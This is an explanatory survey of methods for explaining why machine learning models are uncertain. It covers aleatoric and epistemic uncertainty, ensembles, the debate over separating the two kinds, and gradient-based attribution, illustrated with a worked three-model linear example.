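# Explaining why a machine learning model is uncertain: attribution to inputs and counterfactual explanations

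## What an uncertainty estimate is and what it means to explain one

A machine learning model turns an input, such as a loan application or a set of medical measurements, into a prediction. Many models also estimate how uncertain the prediction is, and people use this estimate to decide when to rely on the model, when to pass a case to a human expert and which data to collect next. But a doctor who sees that a diagnostic model is uncertain about a patient cannot tell from the estimate whether the cause is one odd blood value, the patient's age or a combination of values that is rare in the training data.

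Since about 2017, researchers have built methods that trace a model's uncertainty back to its input. This work grew out of explainable AI, which tries to explain the predictions of complex models, and is still small by comparison. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, list explaining uncertainty as an open problem and call it "under-explored". Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, suggest two practical uses. A data scientist could find out which groups of loan applicants are too rare in the training data and collect more examples of them, and a doctor could look first at the measurements that make a patient unusual for the model.

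### Where uncertainty estimates come from

A predictive distribution assigns a probability to every possible answer for one input. For a classifier, it is a list of class probabilities, such as 0.7 for "will repay" and 0.3 for "will default". For a regression model, which predicts a number, it is a curve over numbers, often a normal distribution. Predictive uncertainty is the spread of this distribution. The usual measures are the variance, the width of an interval that should contain the answer with a stated probability, and the entropy, which for a classifier is highest when all classes are equally likely. Gillis and Trappenberg separate the method that produces the predictions from the measure that summarises them, because most ensembles can be used with most measures. The separation also matters for explanations, because an explanation of uncertainty always concerns one measure computed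 from one kind of model.

The spread has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. Two applicants with identical forms may behave differently, and more forms of the same kind will not change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more data or a better model could reduce. Training a neural network again on the same data might produce different weights and a different answer, but an ordinary network has only one set of weights, so we cannot see its epistemic uncertainty directly.

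A Bayesian neural network deals with this by keeping a whole probability distribution over the weights. It starts from a prior distribution, updates it on the training data D, and averages the predictions of all possible weight settings w according to how probable the data make them:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Practitioners can compute this integral exactly only for the simplest networks, so for others they approximate the distribution over weights and draw samples from it. Gillis and Trappenberg report that the common approximations concentrate around one good setting of the weights and miss quite different settings that fit the data about as well, so they understate the epistemic uncertainty.

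Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, is an approximation of this kind that needs only one training run. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction of a network's hidden units at each step. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on at prediction time and runs the same input through the network many times. Each run uses a slightly different network, and the spread of the outputs is the uncertainty estimate. The method tends to understate epistemic uncertainty, especially on inputs unlike those in the training data (out-of-distribution inputs).

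A deep ensemble is several complete networks that differ only in their random starting weights and in the order in which they see the training data. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, introduced it as a simple alternative to Bayesian neural networks. They recommended averaging the predicted probabilities of five members. Disagreement among the members indicates that the training data have not settled the answer. Gillis and Trappenberg describe deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard, but note that each added member requires more computation and that the advantage shrinks once the individual members are calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence is adjusted to match how often they are right.

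One can also train a network to output a variance. It then has two outputs, a mean μ and a variance σ², and for each training example with true value y the training procedure minimises

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The second term reduces the penalty for an error where the predicted variance is large, and the first term increases with the variance, so the loss is lowest when σ² matches the typical squared error for inputs of that kind. A variance learned this way describes noise and is a poor guide to whether the network has seen enough data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues therefore combined the two ideas in an ensemble whose members each output a mean and a variance. On a toy problem with 20 points scattered around the curve y = x³, the combination gave better uncertainty estimates than the spread of plain point predictions, and the ensemble helped most far from the training points.

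From here on, "ensemble" covers all the cases in which several models, or several random versions of one model, answer the same question.

### Splitting the total into noise and ignorance

For an ensemble of classifiers the usual way to separate the two sources works with entropy. When a label has two possible values and the first has probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

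It is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5. Suppose M members give the probabilities p₁ to p_M, with average p̄. The entropy of the average, H(p̄), is the total uncertainty. The average of the members' own entropies is the aleatoric part, since it is what remains however the question between the members turns out. The difference is the epistemic part:

epistemic = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ)

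Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, derived this split for Bayesian neural networks and identified the difference as the mutual information between the label and the weights. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes this as the reduction in uncertainty about the label that would come from knowing the model's parameters. If all ensemble members agree, knowing which one is right does not reduce that uncertainty, so the term is zero.

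Suppose two ensembles, each with two members, both give an average probability of 0.5. In the first, one member gives 0.9 and the other 0.1. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average, H(0.5) = 1 bit. Each member's own entropy is H(0.9) = H(0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits, so the aleatoric part is 0.47 bits and the epistemic part is 0.53. In the second ensemble, both members give 0.5, so the total and each member's entropy are all 1 bit, and all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. A user who sees only the averaged prediction or its entropy cannot tell these cases apart. In the first case, more labelled examples near the input should show which member is wrong, while in the second there is no disagreement between members to resolve.

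Variance can be split in a similar way. By the law of total variance, the total equals the average of the members' variances (aleatoric) plus the variance of their means (epistemic). If the label in the same example is coded as 0 or 1, the total variance is 0.25 for both ensembles. For the members at 0.9 and 0.1, it divides into 0.09 aleatoric and 0.16 epistemic, so the epistemic share is 64 per cent, compared with 53 per cent using entropy. With both measures, only this ensemble has epistemic uncertainty. Researchers dispute whether either split describes anything beyond the chosen model and features.

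Depeweg and colleagues tested whether the split is useful. They trained a Bayesian network on 750 points from a curve whose noise level changed along the horizontal axis, with most of the points in three clusters. The total entropy did not single out the sparse regions between the clusters, because it also rose wherever the data were noisy. The epistemic part was high where points were rare. They then used each measure to choose new training examples over 150 rounds. On this curve, choosing by epistemic uncertainty gave a final average test log-likelihood (higher is better) of −1.79, against −1.92 for choosing by the total. The gap was wider on a simulated two-dimensional system with more complicated noise, at 1.18 against 0.57. On a third problem, where the total and the epistemic part rose and fell together, the two methods performed about equally.

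All three are toy problems, and the split was only as good as the approximation behind it. One setting of the paper's inference method gave results close to those of a reference method that needs much more computation, but other settings did not. Still, in the simulated system, the epistemic part was highest in a corner where the system's behavior was hard to learn, while the data were scarcest in a different corner. Reading epistemic uncertainty as "too little data here" can therefore mislead.

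### Why an explanation of the prediction is not enough

Explainable AI has many tools for identifying which features drive a prediction, but they can miss the features that drive its uncertainty. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. Two features, X and Z, each take a random value between 0 and 1, and the outcome Y follows a normal distribution with mean X and variance Z². The best prediction of Y is its mean, X, so a standard attribution of the prediction gives X all of the credit and Z none, even though Z alone determines the variance.

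Two inputs with X = 0.5, one with Z = 0.1 and the other with Z = 0.9, get the same prediction, 0.5, and the same attribution for it. But Y has a 95 per cent probability of falling between about 0.3 and 0.7 for the first input, and between about −1.3 and 2.3 for the second. Each doubling of Z adds one bit of entropy, whatever the value of X. Anyone who used the attribution to decide which features to keep would discard Z, the only feature that distinguishes reliable predictions from unreliable ones.

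This example is deliberately extreme because one feature controls the mean and the other controls the spread. In most real models a feature will affect both, so the two explanations will partly overlap, though the amount of overlap is not guaranteed.

Antorán and colleagues give another reason to separate explanations of a prediction from explanations of its uncertainty. An uncertain prediction may depend a good deal on chance elements of training, such as the random starting weights, and an explanation of that prediction then describes the effects of chance. They therefore recommend explaining the prediction when the model is confident and the uncertainty when it is not. Their concern about explaining uncertain predictions is persuasive, but the rule may be too simple. A lender deciding on an application for which the prediction is uncertain will probably want to know both what pushed the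 prediction towards refusal and why it is uncertain.

Explaining a model's uncertainty also differs from explaining its error. LossSHAP, a method that Watson and colleagues discuss, divides a model's loss on an example among the features, which requires the correct answer. An uncertainty estimate is available before anyone knows the answer. This matters in a field like online advertising, where a purchase may come a week after the click. But a model can be confidently wrong, in which case its uncertainty estimate is low and an explanation of that estimate will not reveal the mistake.

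### Two kinds of answer

For a given model and uncertainty measure, the uncertainty estimate is a function of the input, u(x). Most questions people ask about a prediction function also apply to u. So far, the two main kinds of answer have been attribution to inputs and counterfactual explanations.

An uncertainty attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to u(x). *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) formally defines it as a mapping from an input with J features to J numbers, each quantifying the uncertainty that the corresponding feature contributes. In that work the uncertainty estimate aggregates one reconstruction error per feature, so the separate errors can serve directly as the explanation. The variance of an ensemble and the entropy of a prediction are not aggregates of per-feature terms, so a method has to define each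 feature's contribution by comparing the input with something else, usually a baseline. A baseline is a reference input, or a set of replacement values, that represents the absence of a feature's information. Different baselines can give different scores for the same model and input.

An uncertainty counterfactual is another input, close to the original, on which the model is more certain. It shows which small changes to the input would reduce the model's uncertainty. Antorán and colleagues introduced the idea with a method called CLUE, which uses a generative model of realistic inputs to keep the altered input plausible. They use the word "counterfactual" without any causal claim, since the change is only to the data the model receives. For example, if a patient's record with a lower blood pressure would give a more certain diagnosis, it does not follow that treating the blood pressure would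 make the patient's condition any clearer.

For a loan application, an attribution might assign most of the uncertainty to a short credit history and a little to an unusual occupation. A counterfactual might show the same application with four more years of credit history but otherwise unchanged. The attribution ranks the features but does not show which way to change them. The counterfactual gives a direction and an amount, but when it changes several features, it does not show how much each change mattered. The same application may also have several equally close counterfactuals.

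Attribution has become the more common of the two, according to *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026). Both forms are local, meaning that they concern a single input. Global methods identify the features that matter to a model's uncertainty over a whole dataset. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes such methods from its own local approach. A feature can rank low globally and still account for most of the uncertainty in one unusual case.

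### Uncertainty about an explanation

A related line of research with a confusingly similar name measures how reliable an explanation of a prediction is. For example, *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) presents EAGLE, a method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction by querying the model on altered copies of the input. EAGLE gives each contribution a 90 per cent credible interval, a range that contains the contribution with 90 per cent probability under the method's assumptions. For a spam filter, the output shows how strongly each word counts towards "spam" and how precisely the method has estimated that strength. More queries would narrow the intervals but would not change the filter's own uncertainty about the message.

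A model's uncertainty about its prediction can be low while the uncertainty in the explanation is high, or the reverse. For example, a model may be almost certain of its prediction while an explanation method given too little computation returns different scores on every run. When a model is very uncertain, a formula may still give the exact contribution of each feature to that uncertainty.

The uncertainty of a prediction and the uncertainty of its explanation are more closely related in an ensemble. Each member's prediction can be explained separately, and the explanations compared to see how much they vary. Schiller and colleagues note that most researchers would read this variation as uncertainty in the explanation. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2024) uses it to explain the uncertainty of the prediction. According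 to Schiller and colleagues, both readings can be right, provided that each member's feature scores add up to its prediction and depend linearly on it. If the explanation method relies on random sampling, the two readings are no longer equivalent, because part of the variation comes from the sampler, not the ensemble. More generally, a trained model is one draw from a learning procedure that could have produced others, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats it as an open question whether an attribution should therefore be a distribution instead of a list of numbers.

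### A running example

A very small ensemble is enough to compare the methods. It has three linear models and two features, x₁ and x₂:

| Model | Formula | Prediction at x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ + 3x₂ | 5 |
| 2 | 2x₁ + 2x₂ | 6 |
| 3 | 3x₁ + x₂ | 7 |

The average prediction is 6. The uncertainty estimate is the variance of the three predictions, in the form that Bley and colleagues use, which divides by the number of models:

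s² = ((5 − 6)² + (6 − 6)² + (7 − 6)²) / 3 = 2/3

Statistical software often divides by one less than the number of models, which would give a variance of 1 here and rescales every result by the same factor. None of the three models outputs a noise variance, so the whole estimate measures disagreement between the models, which is the epistemic part of the variance split.

The same calculation works for any input. The average of the three formulas is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Model 2 always equals the average, model 3 differs from it by x₁ − x₂, and model 1 differs by the same amount with the opposite sign. So in general

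s² = (2/3)(x₁ − x₂)²

The average prediction depends on the sum of the two features, while the variance depends on the difference between them. Adding 1 to both features raises the average prediction by 4 and doesn't change the variance. The variance is zero whenever the features are equal, even at x₁ = x₂ = 1000, where all three models predict 4000 but there may well be no training examples nearby. The variance measures how much these three models disagree, so it can be zero even when their shared prediction is wrong.

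An attribution for the input (2, 1) must divide 2/3 between x₁ and x₂, although the formula depends only on their difference. A counterfactual is a nearby input with a smaller difference, and there are many such inputs.

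## Choosing which uncertainty to explain

The three-model ensemble has only one quantity to explain, the variance of its predictions. A classifier usually has several, because the same class probabilities can be used to compute the total entropy, its aleatoric and epistemic parts, and the variance across members. Watson and colleagues give formulas for the first three and leave the choice to practitioners. When they tried their method on handwritten digits that people often confuse, such as 4 and 9, the upper loop of a 9 reduced the epistemic uncertainty, while the contributions to the aleatoric part were mixed across the image. Because the explanations can differ in this way, practitioners need to choose which uncertainty to explain before they choose a method.

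### What each target is good for

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) derives the measure of uncertainty from the decision that the prediction serves. It defines uncertainty as the loss expected from the best available action under the model's own probabilities. If a forecaster has to name one number and the penalty is the squared error, the best action is to name the mean, and the expected loss is the variance. If the forecaster has to state probabilities and the penalty is −log of the probability given to the true outcome, the best action is to state the model's distribution unchanged, and the expected loss is its entropy. People who use the same model for different decisions may therefore need explanations of different quantities.

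An explanation of the total entropy identifies which features make the predicted class uncertain. It can support a decision to withhold a prediction, but it doesn't help choose between remedies, because noise in the data and lack of knowledge both raise the total.

The two parts are supposed to supply that reason. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with photographs. If an object is clearly visible but unfamiliar to the model, the epistemic part should be high, and a person or a better model may well recognise it. If something hides the object, the aleatoric part should be high. A person looking at the same photograph can't do any better, so the remedy is to take another picture. Explaining the epistemic part can therefore help someone decide whether to defer and which training examples to collect.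 An explanation of the aleatoric part can help them decide which measurement to repeat or, if that is impossible, how much noise to accept.

De Jong and colleagues point out an exception to this rule. Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only given the features the model receives, and people often have information that the model lacks. A doctor can examine the patient, and a loan officer can ask for bank statements, so deferring a case with high aleatoric uncertainty sometimes helps.

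For a model that predicts a number, explaining the variance of an ensemble's mean predictions answers the narrower question of which features make these models disagree. The answer informs the same actions as an explanation of the epistemic part. For class probabilities, the variance and the epistemic part are also close mathematically. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a result by Smith and Gal that the variance of the class probabilities, averaged over classes, is proportional to the leading term of the mutual information. The paper then splits the epistemic uncertainty by class, so someone who wants to know which diagnosis the models disagree about could explain the part belonging to a single class.

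The width of a prediction interval suits a user who has to plan for a range of outcomes, such as a hospital deciding how many beds to keep free. An explanation of the width shows which features widen the interval, and the user can respond by holding a larger reserve or waiting for better information. If the predictive distribution is normal, a 95 per cent interval is about 3.9 standard deviations wide, so width, variance and entropy all rank inputs in the same order. The scores still differ, because doubling the standard deviation doubles the width but quadruples the variance.

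A second model trained on the squared errors of the first can provide a width. Watson and colleagues did this on simulated data in which five features controlled the mean and five others the variance. The second model's attributions clustered around zero for the features that affected only the mean. But like any learned variance, this width can be too small where training data are scarce.

### Checking the estimate before explaining it

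An attribution method will divide any uncertainty estimate among the inputs, even a poor estimate. Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that uncertainty computed from a model reflects only that model's beliefs, and that judging those beliefs requires outside data. Users should therefore test an estimate on cases not used in training before explaining it.

Calibration is the usual starting point. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. For intervals, the corresponding check is how often the 90 per cent intervals contain the outcome. A good average can hide poor calibration for a minority. If six applicants in seven are of a common type, intervals that contain the outcome for 95 per cent of them and only 60 per cent of the rest still reach 90 per cent coverage overall. The rare applicants are probably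 the ones whose uncertainty someone wants explained.

Calibration alone doesn't make a model's uncertainty worth explaining. A classifier that reports 0.8 confidence for every case and is right 80 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its uncertainty never varies, so there is nothing to trace to the input. A user also needs to know whether uncertainty is higher for wrong predictions than for right ones. The standard measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

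Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, ran both checks and several others on nineteen uncertainty methods, mainly with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Most methods scored within 0.014 of an ordinary network, trained without any special treatment of uncertainty, at ranking errors. Temperature scaling, which rescales a trained network's outputs with one number fitted on separate data, was far better calibrated than the ordinary network but no better at ranking errors.

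Unusual inputs need a separate check. Mucsányi and colleagues mixed ordinary photographs with an equal number that were corrupted enough to cut accuracy by 27 per cent, and tested whether the uncertainty was higher for the corrupted ones. The Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an input's internal representation in the network lies from those of the training data, scored best. But it was the only method they had trained on corruptions of that kind, and its advantage disappeared at the next level of severity. It was also poor at ranking errors among ordinary photographs. DDU, which rests on a similar idea, came last with an AUROC of 0.675. A lender running this check should use the kinds of unusual applications it expects to receive, since success on one kind of unusual input may not carry over to another.

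When several people have labelled each case, an aleatoric estimate can be compared with their disagreement, which is an outside measure of ambiguity. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two was 0.37 to 0.46 for almost all the methods. The highest achievable correlation is unknown, though it is below 1 because many images have the same level of disagreement. Mucsányi and colleagues still see clear room for improvement.

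Results on one dataset poorly predict results on another. When ImageNet photographs were corrupted enough to push accuracy below 25 per cent, the uncertainty estimates still ranked errors almost as well as before. On CIFAR-10, which has much smaller pictures, the estimates got worse as accuracy fell. The order of the methods also changed substantially between the two datasets on nine of the thirteen tasks.

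### False certainty at (10, 10)

The running example shows why the check on unusual inputs matters. Suppose the training data consisted of the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), with outcomes 4, 8 and 12. All three models fit these points exactly. They also all predict 40 at (10, 10), so the variance there is zero even though the input is far from the training data. At (2, 1), the models disagree because the data determine what happens when both features rise together but not how much each feature contributes, so this disagreement reflects a real lack of information.

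The three models also agree at (10, 10), but there they agree because all of them are linear. That input is about 9.9 units from the nearest training point, whereas (2, 1) is only 1 unit away, and the training data don't show whether the linear trend continues beyond (3, 3). If the true outcome levels off at 12, the ensemble's prediction is wrong by 28, even though its estimated uncertainty is zero.

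A second ensemble makes the hidden assumption visible. Let s = x₁ + x₂ and give its members the form

2s + c(s − 2)(s − 4)(s − 6), with c = −0.01, 0 and 0.01

These models also fit the training points exactly, because the added term is zero when s is 2, 4 or 6. At (10, 10) they predict about −0.3, 40 and 80.3, with a variance of about 1,084. At (2, 1), where the linear ensemble had a variance of 2/3, their variance is 0.0006. The two ensembles fit the same data equally well and have the same average prediction at both inputs, but they include different alternatives.

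Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) note in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that epistemic uncertainty also arises when the model family does not contain the truth, and that researchers often leave this source out because it is hard to treat formally. In the extreme case, the family is a single model. According to *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024), a learner that outputs one probability distribution has an epistemic uncertainty of zero, since it treats that distribution as exactly known. The three linear models are in effect one model at (10, 10), so their epistemic uncertainty there is in effect zero too.

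For the same reason, epistemic uncertainty does not reliably rise with distance from the training data. Kendall and Gal wrote in 2017 that it does rise, but Bickford Smith and colleagues call the implication misleading. Neither kind of explanation would flag the input at (10, 10), because an attribution could only describe why the variance is low, and a search for a more certain input would stop where it began. A simple measure of distance to the training data, computed separately, would flag it.

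### Whether the two parts can be separated

Objections to the entropy split concern what its terms measure, not its algebra. Wimmer and colleagues consider a classifier with two classes and an unknown probability θ for the first. A common way to represent complete ignorance is to treat every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The formula then gives 0.28 bits of epistemic and 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty, although one would expect nearly all of it to be epistemic. The epistemic part reaches its maximum of 1 bit only when θ is certain to be either 0 or 1, with equal chances, but a learner in that position clearly knows more than a completely ignorant one. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses better than it measures ignorance. The zero at (10, 10) fits this reading, since the linear models do not conflict there.

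Wimmer and colleagues also question whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to the total. Before any training, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If both use the same scale, subtracting the epistemic part from the total leaves an aleatoric part of zero, however noisy the labels are. They suggest that the difference is at best a lower bound on the true noise.

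Their experiments used two kinds of model, a deep ensemble of ten networks and a Laplace approximation, which trains one network and places a normal distribution around its weights. They trained both on image datasets, using between 1 and 100 per cent of the available examples. Adding examples does not change the noise in the data, yet in three of four cases the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as the training set grew. In another test, the models learned to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones and then received random polygons. Both reported more uncertainty, as they should. The Laplace approximation put almost all of the increase in the epistemic part, while the deep ensemble raised both.

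Mucsányi and colleagues looked for the same problem on a larger scale. They split the uncertainty of each of twelve methods into two parts and compared how the parts ranked ImageNet images. The rank correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods. It is hard to argue that two estimates measure different things if they rank images in nearly the same order. Some correlation is natural because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in ImageNet, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They computed that limit from the models' own epistemic estimates, which makes it less reliable.

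De Jong and colleagues give the most direct reply in a February 2026 version of their paper. If noise and ignorance occur together in a dataset, two correct estimates of them must be correlated, so correlation alone cannot prove that the estimates have failed. A better test changes one source at a time. They varied the amount of training data from 1 to 100 per cent to change the epistemic uncertainty, and randomly swapped between 0 and 100 per cent of the labels to change the aleatoric uncertainty. Each estimate should change with its own source but not with the other. Since nobody can observe the true uncertainty, they used the change in accuracy as a stand-in.

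On four smaller datasets, no method passed completely. On ImageNet, with a deep ensemble trained from scratch and the entropy split, the result was lopsided:

| Estimate | Correlation when the amount of data changed | Correlation when the label noise changed |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | 0.974 (should be near 1) | 0.015 (should be near 0) |
| Aleatoric | 0.947 (should be near 0) | 0.999 (should be near 1) |

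These are absolute values of correlations. The epistemic estimate behaved as intended, but the aleatoric estimate changed with the amount of data as well as with the noise. On CIFAR-10, it rose as the training set grew, whereas Wimmer and colleagues found that it fell on the same dataset. De Jong and colleagues trained for more rounds when they had fewer examples, which may explain the difference.

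The good result for the epistemic part has limits. When de Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three networks on CIFAR-10 from the same pretrained weights, the epistemic estimates became very small and both unwanted correlations exceeded 0.9. Many practitioners build models this way because training from scratch takes a lot of compute. The test also averages over a dataset, while an uncertainty explanation concerns one input. De Jong and colleagues say that good separation on average doesn't guarantee good separation for a single input.

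Bickford Smith and colleagues go further and recommend replacing the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They argue that researchers use these two words for too many quantities, including the spread of the data, the model's expected error and the uncertainty that would remain after infinite training. They define the reducible part as the expected fall in uncertainty after more data, which depends on the loss function, the learning procedure and how the data are collected. The usual epistemic term only estimates this fall. In simulations with simple models, the estimate could be far off when there were few observations, because a model that has seen little data also predicts future data badly.

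The same term came closer to the information that the next observation would provide about the model's parameters. This may explain why it has been useful for choosing training examples, as it was for Depeweg and colleagues. In comparisons by Bickford Smith and colleagues, selecting examples by this term worked better than selecting them by total entropy, although total entropy was the better estimate of the long-run reduction in uncertainty. A high epistemic value at an input is therefore a reasonable argument for labelling a few similar cases now, but a poor forecast of how much uncertainty will eventually disappear.

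The dispute is still open. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) agrees that the two terms have too many meanings but proposes a different remedy, a single risk that includes both the uncertainty terms and a bias term for the comparison with outside data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) rejects the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty in its title.

There is still a good case for keeping the distinction, because asking an expert and taking a new photograph are different actions, and total entropy cannot help anyone choose between them. But the evidence undermines the habit of computing both kinds of uncertainty from one formula. Mucsányi and colleagues found a more promising pair of estimates by combining separate methods. The Mahalanobis distance responded to unusual inputs and was unrelated to human disagreement about labels, and its rank correlation with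 an ordinary network's uncertainty was only 0.15.

### What a disputed estimate does to its explanation

An attribution of epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty inherits every fault of the underlying estimate. Suppose a lender's aleatoric estimate is high for an applicant mainly because the training data contain few self-employed people. An accurate attribution of that estimate might put most of the weight on declared income, which would lead the lender to ask for the income figures again. New figures would not help, because the problem is a lack of similar cases. The error is in the estimate, so a better attribution method would lead to the same request.

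Two estimators can also give opposite explanations for one input. At (10, 9) in the running example, the variance of the linear ensemble is 2/3 and depends only on the difference between the features, so raising x₂ to 10 removes it. The variance of the curved ensemble is about 733 and depends only on the sum of the features, and the same change increases it to 1,084. The three training points give no reason to prefer either ensemble. An explanation should therefore name the estimator along with the target. If a second reasonable estimator is practical to run, it is worth checking whether it gives the same explanation.

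The table assumes that the estimate has passed the checks that match its intended use.

| Target | Suitable estimator | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Total entropy | Entropy of the averaged class probabilities, after calibration | These features leave the class open for this model. The cause could be noise, ignorance or both. |
| Aleatoric part | Average entropy of the members, trained on plenty of data and compared with repeated labels where they exist | Outcomes look mixed given these features. A repeated measurement or a new feature may help. |
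| Epistemic part | Mutual information from a deep ensemble trained from scratch, plus a separate distance check | The members conflict because of these features. Similar labelled cases or an expert may help, but the size of the gain is unknown. |
| Ensemble variance | Variance of the members' mean predictions, plus a separate distance check | These features make these particular models disagree. A variance of zero is no evidence that they are right. |
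| Prediction-interval width | An interval method with tested coverage, including coverage for rare groups | These features widen the range to plan for. The width alone does not separate noise from ignorance. |

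## Attributing uncertainty with gradients or a dedicated uncertainty output

The simplest way to attribute an uncertainty estimate is to measure how quickly it changes as each feature changes. For a neural network, ordinary training software can compute the slope of the estimate with respect to every feature in one backward pass, which applies the chain rule layer by layer from the output to the input.

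### Sensitivity analysis

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, used these slopes to rank features over a whole dataset. For feature i and N test inputs, their score is

Iᵢ = (1/N) Σ |∂σ(xₙ) / ∂xᵢ|

where σ is the square root of either the epistemic or the aleatoric part of the variance. Their networks also take a random number z as an input, which stands for influences that nobody measured. Changing z while keeping the weights fixed gives the aleatoric part, and changing the weights gives the epistemic part. For each test input they drew 200 sets of weights and ran each set with 200 values of z, so every slope rests on 40,000 runs of the network.

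They first tried the method on 500 points from a function with known sources of uncertainty:

y = 7 sin(x₁) + 3 |cos(x₂/2)| ε

Here ε is random noise. The feature x₂ affects only the amount of noise, while x₁ sets the shape of the curve and has few examples at high values. The method correctly attributed epistemic uncertainty to x₁ and aleatoric uncertainty to x₂. Depeweg and colleagues also ran it on eight real datasets, where the true sources of uncertainty are unknown. In data from a power plant, for example, air temperature and pressure had the highest aleatoric scores. The researchers attribute this to combustion processes that the recorded features only partly describe. That explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

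A slope can give a high score to a feature that never varies in the data. In a dataset on ships' gas turbines, the temperature and pressure of the air entering the compressor have the same value in every record. The network had learned no effect of either on the prediction, but both had high epistemic scores because any departure from the usual value would make the network very uncertain. An operator could use these scores as a warning to keep both values where they are. But the scores cannot explain why the network is more uncertain about one record than another, since neither feature differs between records.

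Slopes are also least informative where a classifier is most uncertain. With two classes, the slope of the entropy with respect to the probability p is log₂((1 − p)/p). This slope is −3.2 at p = 0.9 but zero at p = 0.5, where the entropy is highest, so every feature gets a score of zero there.

The method also treats each feature in isolation, a drawback that Depeweg and colleagues acknowledge, whereas real features change together. Following the slopes towards lower uncertainty may therefore lead to an applicant aged 25 with 20 years of employment, or to a photograph covered in faint noise. Such inputs have lower estimated uncertainty but don't resemble any real case. CLUE did better than sensitivity analysis when Antorán and colleagues compared the two.

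In the running example, the variance is (2/3)(x₁ − x₂)², and its slopes at (2, 1) are 4/3 for x₁ and −4/3 for x₂. The signs show that raising x₁ would increase the disagreement between the models and raising x₂ would reduce it, but Depeweg and colleagues discard the signs before averaging. The slopes measure the change in variance per unit of a feature, so they don't divide the variance of 2/3 between the features.

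### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Multiplying each slope by the feature's value gives scores in the units of the variance. At (2, 1) these scores are 8/3 and −4/3, which add up to 4/3, twice the variance. The total is too large because the variance grows with the square of the difference between the features, so its slope at the input is twice its average slope from the origin to the input.

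Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, uses the average slope instead. It moves in a straight line from a baseline b to the input x, averages each feature's slope along the way, and multiplies the result by the distance that the feature has moved:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂u(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores always add up to u(x) − u(b), a property called completeness. On the straight line from the origin to (2, 1), the point a fraction α of the way along is (2α, α), and the slopes there are 4α/3 and −4α/3. Their averages along the line are 2/3 and −2/3. Multiplying these by the distances 2 and 1 gives scores of 4/3 and −2/3, which add up to the variance, 2/3.

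It is tempting to read this as "x₁ caused the disagreement and x₂ removed a third of it", taking the sizes of the two scores together, or "half of it", taking one as a fraction of the other. Neither statement survives a change of baseline:

| Baseline | Variance at the baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 4/3 | −2/3 | 2/3 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
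| (1.5, 1.5) | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| (0, 1) | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The points (1, 1) and (2, 2) are both training examples one unit from the input. The input has an unusually high x₁ compared with (1, 1) and an unusually low x₂ compared with (2, 2). Both descriptions are correct, so the scores mean little unless the user knows the baseline. With (0, 1) as the baseline, both scores are zero because the models disagree just as much there as at the input. A baseline for uncertainty should therefore have low uncertainty and be a case the user would find a sensible comparison, such as a typical applicant about whom the lender's model is certain.

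For images, the usual baseline is a black picture. Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021) point out in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* that black pixels in the original then get a score of zero because they match the baseline. Most pictures along the path from the baseline to the original also don't resemble the training data, which adds noise to the scores. The results can still make sense. In one photograph from a dog-or-cat task, integrated gradients attributed much of the entropy to a leash and a human hand.

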